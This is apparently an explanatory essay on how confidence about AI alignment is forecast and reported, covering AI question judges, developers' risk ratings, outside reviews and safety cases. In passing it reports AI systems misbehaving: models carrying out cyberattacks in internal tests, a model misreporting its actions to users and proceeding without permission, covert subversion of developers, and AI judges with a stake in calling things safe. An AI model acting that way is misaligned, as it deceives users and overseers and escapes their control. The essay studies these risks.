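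Bosse and colleagues started from Beta(1, 1), the same distribution as for the unknown coin. Three bad questions in 100 then give an estimated rate of 4/102, or 3.9%, with a plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4%. Four mistakes give 5/102, or 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. The ranges are wide because the sample is small. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, so by this measure the AI system did at least as well as human question writers. When outside forecasters judged 149 of the questions by reading them, they rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, though a badly worded question can still have an obvious answer once events have played out.

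These error rates apply to questions such as whether a US regulator will approve a certain eye drug by 31 December. To pass the checks, a question needed the top rating for clarity, and an agent had to be very certain that an AI system could resolve it. "Will researchers solve alignment?" would fail both tests. The low error rates therefore show that AI can recognise and write clear questions, but they are little evidence of whether it can make an unclear question scorable.

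The three Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions. All five annulments came from Opus, which saw only the questions they disagreed about. An AI judge that treated unclear outcomes as the Gemini agents did would probably give a firm yes or no on whether alignment is solved, even if the evidence didn't support either answer.

Some people already plan to use AI this way. The Manifold question *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?*, which stood at 35%, is due to resolve a year after AGI arrives. Its creator intends to decide mainly by asking three leading AI systems whether AI researchers and leading AIs have agreed on a clear safety plan. Those systems would have a stake in the answer, since they might have a reason to say that everything was safe if they were misaligned. Three systems trained on similar data could also easily make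 the same mistake.

### What AI forecasters can and can't do yet

AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions with clear answers, according to Astral Codex Ten. Breaking a question into parts seems to help them. Bosse and colleagues had an AI system write three to five smaller questions for each of 500 questions and forecast those first. Its average Brier score on the main questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Part of the gain may have come from newer information, since the extra research happened two days later.

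The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, which make up a tree, about a year before the Astral Codex Ten post. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the format. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. If AI becomes good at conditional questions, it could fill in much larger trees. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four events, and ten events would have 1,024 combinations.

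Policymakers usually want to know what an action would cause, which a conditional forecast may not show. For example, a catastrophe might be more likely in futures where governments restrict AI only because governments tend to act when they see danger. Researchers can't rerun history to check, so the institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens. This gives them correct answers to causal questions, though for a much simpler world.

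No similar test exists for an undefined outcome. Researchers can measure how often AI judges agree with one another or with a human panel about whether alignment is solved, but they have no correct answer to check the verdicts against.

Forecasts about AI have also been worse than the general record suggests. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of several famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten cites this as one example of forecasters underestimating AI progress every year. Some experts blame a single mistake about the speed of progress, which would affect many forecasts at once. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly for AI. The institute's researchers said that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress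 doesn't fix this, because the forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

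## How developers and reviewers report confidence that models are aligned

AI companies have to decide whether to train and release a model before any forecast about it can resolve. Some now publish a judgement of the risk, and outside reviewers check the reasoning. In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low".

### What "low" covered

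The rating applied to Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide to the report. Those models included Model 2, which staff used heavily but the public couldn't use. The rating doesn't contradict Hubinger's credence of more than 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade, since most of the models that would matter for his forecast don't exist yet. Hubinger had also internally reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's trial run for these assessments.

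The table shows how the rating changed over ten months.

| Published | Main models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

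These ratings are words, not percentages. In April, Anthropic judged that the risk had risen but kept the label "very low". If that label covers everything below 1%, the risk could rise ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, under the same label. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the label changed in August, and that the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. So the rating responds to evidence, but readers can't tell how much the estimated risk changed.

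The ratings may also be about different events. The category was "sabotage" in February and "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. In the pilot, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), "very low" meant that the models posed no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. That definition doesn't specify how large a risk or contribution has to be to count as significant.

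The February edition, also titled *Risk Report* (2026), is more specific about the harm. Anthropic used "catastrophic" in what it called the word's plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, rather than adopting the numerical thresholds in laws such as California's. It described the harm from sabotage as an increase in the chance of a catastrophe, for example a proportional rise of 50% or more. A 50% rise would take a 10% chance to 15%.

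This outcome fails the clarity test, because even a complete record of the future wouldn't show how much the sabotage had raised the probability of a catastrophe. A low rating could also conceal a large expected loss. Suppose sabotage on this scale has a 2% chance of happening, and the catastrophe is human extinction, with a 10% chance if there is no sabotage. The possibility of sabotage then adds

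0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points, to the chance of extinction. By Gowers' calculation, that is equivalent to about eight million lives.

SiliconANGLE described this category as covering "smaller hazards", though in February Anthropic had rated its potential impact nearly as high as that of the company's top threats. Readers of the article would have taken "low" to mean a small chance of something fairly minor.

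Anthropic also assessed two risks in February. The marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. The absolute risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. A company's marginal risk could be low only because its rivals' systems are just as dangerous, so readers need to know which risk "low risk" refers to.

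### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

In October, METR staff examined the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they thought so mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

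There is no contradiction here, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is bad. The probability that the risk is low is

P(argument holds) + P(argument fails) × P(risk is low even so).

Suppose a reviewer gives a 40% chance that a company's argument for low risk holds. If it fails, she still thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is low, because the models are too weak to do much harm. Her credence that the risk is low is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 94%.

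Now suppose the company builds a much stronger model and makes the same argument for it. If she no longer relies on a model's weakness to keep people safe, the 90% might fall to 50%. Her credence in the conclusion would then fall from 94% to 70%, although her opinion of the argument hasn't changed. The 94% had low resilience, and a listener who knew only that she agreed with the company would not have expected this drop.

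The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic cited its risk report when it said it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safety measures held. If Jurkovic and colleagues are right about why the risk was low, the models would also have to stay limited for the risk to stay low, and Anthropic is trying to make them more capable.

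In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR graded its agreement with claims separately from the rigour of the analysis and the adequacy of the information. Anthropic had claimed in its February report that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. The reviewers judged that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion.

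METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August version of that section, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But the review finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. SiliconANGLE apparently describes the same threshold as a doubling of the pace of AI progress from before AI began to speed it up. Anthropic thought the models hadn't reached it, though it was less confident than before.

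A numerical threshold reveals disagreements that a vague word like "low" can hide. But even a threshold for how much AI speeds up research isn't easy to check, since researchers have to estimate how fast they would have progressed without AI.

How much we can learn from an outside review depends partly on its terms. Jurkovic and colleagues described theirs as "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it asked only for minor changes. If it had vetoed a harsher review, though, the public might never have known. The guard in the three prisoners puzzle presents the same difficulty. For the November review, Anthropic gave METR much more non-public data, and METR had the right to tell readers if the company removed anything.

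Developers can rate likelihood and confidence separately, as the climate panel does. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

### How four doubts become "very unlikely"

One claim in Anthropic's August report is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. The report supports this with four lines of evidence:

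- experience with earlier models, which makes such misalignment "unlikely"
- experience with training processes that researchers designed to produce bad behaviour, which makes it "somewhat unlikely"
- the way the company trained these particular models, which also makes it "somewhat unlikely"
- the company's alignment tests, which make it "unlikely"

None of the four supports "very unlikely" alone, but they might do so together. Suppose someone starts at even odds. Evidence that makes misalignment "unlikely" would bring her down to 20%, or odds of 1:4, and evidence that makes it "somewhat unlikely" would bring her down to a third, or odds of 1:2. If the four lines of evidence are independent, her odds after seeing all of them are

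1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/64,

which is a probability of about 1.5%. If all four repeat the same information, she should stop at 20%. (These percentages are only illustrations of the words.)

The truth is probably in between. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the tests of those models would have caught serious misalignment, so a blind spot in the tests would weaken at least two of the four lines. The same problem arose with Lohn's two experts.

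### Safety cases

OpenAI is developing safety cases as a more formal way to present such arguments. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write them in other industries where accidents can be disastrous. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models change in complex ways as they become more capable.

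By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as one of its new processes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. Because OpenAI "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", it also restricts what models can reach during training. Reviewers therefore decide whether all the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and access, and don't have to decide whether it is aligned.

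This question is narrower than the one Anthropic answered in August by rating many models at one date. It also has the advantage of being tied to a decision, since an OpenAI review determines whether one model may go on to the next stage. The word "sufficient" still needs a threshold.

A company can also decide whether to release a model without stating a probability. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* recounts that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor. The model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had an older model for comparison and needed to know only that the new one was worse in ways that mattered.

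Such comparisons depend on the tests used. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (an eval is a test of a model's behaviour). Anthropic noted that scores can change with details such as whether the questions are multiple-choice. A model that refuses to discuss suicide at all could score well on a test that counts refusals, yet fail to help someone who needs it.

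OpenAI has also invited outsiders to check parts of its argument. A team of six from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, will spend four months assessing four claims, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out subversion.
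- Models have not attempted it while employees were using them.
- If a model did attempt it, people could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to investigate than "our models are aligned". The claim about attempts, for example, is false if there has been even one. But the claims depend on one another. If people can't detect the reasoning behind subversion, their not having noticed an attempt is weaker evidence that there wasn't one.

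### Putting a number on a safety case

A safety case divides its main claim into smaller claims until each one rests directly on evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the main claim is that releasing an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim rests on two smaller ones, that the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

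A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in the argument, such as the possibility that the people who tested the system were less skilled than real attackers. The writers can answer a defeater with more evidence, change the system, or accept that some doubt remains. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside the company look for defeaters too.

Some steps need a forecast, such as whether criminals will find better ways to use the system after its release. For these, Barrett and colleagues use the Delphi method with language models in place of the experts, so anyone can reproduce the estimates and read the reasoning, though this doesn't make the estimates accurate.

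Once each step has a probability, the writers can combine them. If an argument has ten steps that must all hold, and each has a 95% chance of holding, the chance that the whole argument holds depends on how the doubts about the steps are related.

| Relation between the doubts | Calculation | Chance that all ten steps hold |
|---|---|---|
| No two steps ever fail together | 1 − 10 × 0.05 | 50% |
| The steps are independent | 0.95^10 | 60% |
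| If one step fails, they all fail | 0.95 | 95% |

If nobody knows how the doubts are related, the answer could be anything from 50% to 95%. Barrett and colleagues use the first two calculations, which they call the "sum of doubts" and "product" methods. They applied both to a small, seven-component part of the hacking case and found that they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each component to be 95% confident in the claim.

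Someone who started from Beta(1, 1), as for the unknown coin, would have to see 141 successes in a row to reach that standard of 99.3% confidence in the next one. An engineer can test a valve 141 times, but no one has a record of 141 earlier forecasts about criminals' use of powerful AI. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach in steps that depend on the future, and harder still for a complete safety case.

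A careless or dishonest company could also get a higher result from the product method by dividing its argument into fewer steps. If people tend to give about 95% to any step that seems solid, a careful argument with ten steps gets about 60%, while an argument with the single step "our tests show that the model is safe" gets 95%. To be consistent, someone who gives 95% to the single step should give about 99.5% to each of the ten independent steps it contains. Few people can tell 95% from 99.5% by intuition, so the result may depend mostly on how finely the writers divided the argument.

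The calculation also leaves out defeaters that nobody has thought of. One claim in Anthropic's August report is that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. It is hard to see what evidence could justify giving that claim a probability of 99.3%.

Barrett and colleagues accept that credible numbers are difficult to get, but think that trying to get them leads to better safety cases. One reason to agree is that even rough numbers can show which doubt to work on first. Suppose a safety case depends on ten independent steps, nine with a 95% chance of holding and one with a 70% chance. The chance that all ten hold is 44%. Raising the weak step to 95% brings that to 60%, whereas making one of the strong steps certain brings it only to 46%. The weak step would still deserve attention first if its true value were 60% or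 80%.

They also suggest that a safety case might be stronger with several different arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 60% chance of being sound, there is an 84% chance that at least one is. The gain disappears if the same mistake would make both arguments unsound.

Barrett and colleagues also suggest putting a probability inside the claim. "The system poses no cyber risk" is hard to defend. "The chance of more than $1 billion in damage is at most 1%" is a weaker claim, so the argument for it may be stronger. The probability in the claim is separate from people's confidence in the argument. They illustrate this with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and is right 19 times out of 20, where the 95% describes her forecasting rather than the weather.

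To act, people need to combine the two. Suppose they are 90% confident in the argument that the chance of damage is at most 1%, and think that if the argument is wrong, the chance could be 20%. The overall chance is then up to

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.9%.

More than two-thirds of that comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the company lowered its claimed figure from 1% to one in a million, with the same confidence in the argument, the overall chance would still be about 2%. A tiny risk estimate is therefore of little use without great confidence in the argument behind it.

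### Rewriting "I am 80% confident that alignment will go well"

Suppose an adviser says this to a government that is considering a law. Under the law, companies would need an independent safety review before releasing their most capable models. The minister can't use her statement as it stands, because "go well" has no boundary and no date, and she hasn't said whether she is assuming that the law passes. After some questions, she might replace it with this:

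> I am 80% confident that before 1 January 2031 no single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage because an AI system did something that neither its developer nor its user had authorised. This assumes that companies keep releasing more capable models and that the law does not pass. If the law passes, I would be 85% confident. A panel of three accident investigators, whom we appoint now, will decide by majority vote whether such an incident has occurred. My confidence could be anywhere from 65% to 90%, depending on how well safety tests predict behaviour in real use. If an incident of this kind causes at least one death or $10 million in damage before 2029, I will lower my 80% to 60%. If not, I will raise it to 90%.

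The table sets out where each element comes from.

| Element | Her choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and threshold | Unauthorised action by an AI system, with over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Convention |
| Date | Before 1 January 2031 | Convention |
| Condition | More capable models and no law | Convention, chosen to fit the decision |
| Judge | Three investigators | Convention |
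| Number | 80% | Evidence from tests and past incidents, plus judgement |
| Range | 65–90% | Evidence, plus an assumption about tests at each end |
| Resilience | 60% or 90% after a smaller incident, or none, before 2029 | Judgement about what the evidence would mean |
| Decision | Whether to pass the law | Evidence about costs and effects, plus a view of how bad the losses are |

She took the threshold from OpenAI's governance framework, as Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes it. The threshold treats 50 deaths and a loss of $1 billion as equivalent, or $20 million per life, while the thresholds in the two expert surveys implied $100,000 and $2 billion per life. No evidence could show that 50 deaths is the correct number, but a convention is still useful if everyone knows about it. It would be misleading to lower the bar for "going well" so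 that the probability came out at 80%.

Readers can use the elements that rest on convention to check the others. For example, her 80% means a 20% chance of a serious incident. Answers from the experts on the longitudinal panel implied about a 15.5% chance, by 2031, of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Her lower financial threshold should make her figure higher than theirs, while her requirement that the action be unauthorised should make it lower. Her 20% is at least not absurd, though she and the panel could both be wrong.

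As in the earlier example of the $100 million theft, her figures for resilience imply a probability for the warning sign. They average to 80% only if she gives the smaller incident a one-in-three chance:

1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 90% = 80%.

Suppose the reviews would cost a fiftieth of the loss from a serious incident and prevent a quarter of such incidents. By the rule for precautions, the law is worth passing if the chance of an incident is above (1/50)/(1/4), or 8%. The minister's whole range for that chance, 10–35%, is above 8%, so she doesn't need to settle how well the tests predict real behaviour before passing the law. She also has no reason to wait until 2029 to see whether the smaller incident happens, because even if it doesn't, her central figure would fall only to 10%, still above the threshold.

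If a pause in AI development would cause 15% as much harm as the outcome it is meant to prevent, and would halve the risk, it is justified only if the risk is above 30%. Her central figure of 20% is below that threshold, but the top of her range is above it, and a smaller incident would raise her figure to 40%. Her statement therefore supports the law now and gives the minister a reason to reconsider a pause if such an incident occurs.

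She includes the 85% forecast because the minister may take her advice. The 80% forecast assumes the law doesn't pass, so nobody can score it if the law does. She gets the 85% by removing a quarter of the 20% risk, which leaves 15%. The panel can score whichever forecast applies, but it can't observe what would have happened under the other choice, so the minister will learn little from one result about whether the law worked.

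The rewrite omits much of what people mean by alignment going well. An AI system could gain people's trust throughout the 2020s and turn on them in 2035, and the panel would have recorded a success. If the adviser worries about this, she should give a separate probability for it, with a wider range and less hope that anyone will ever score it.
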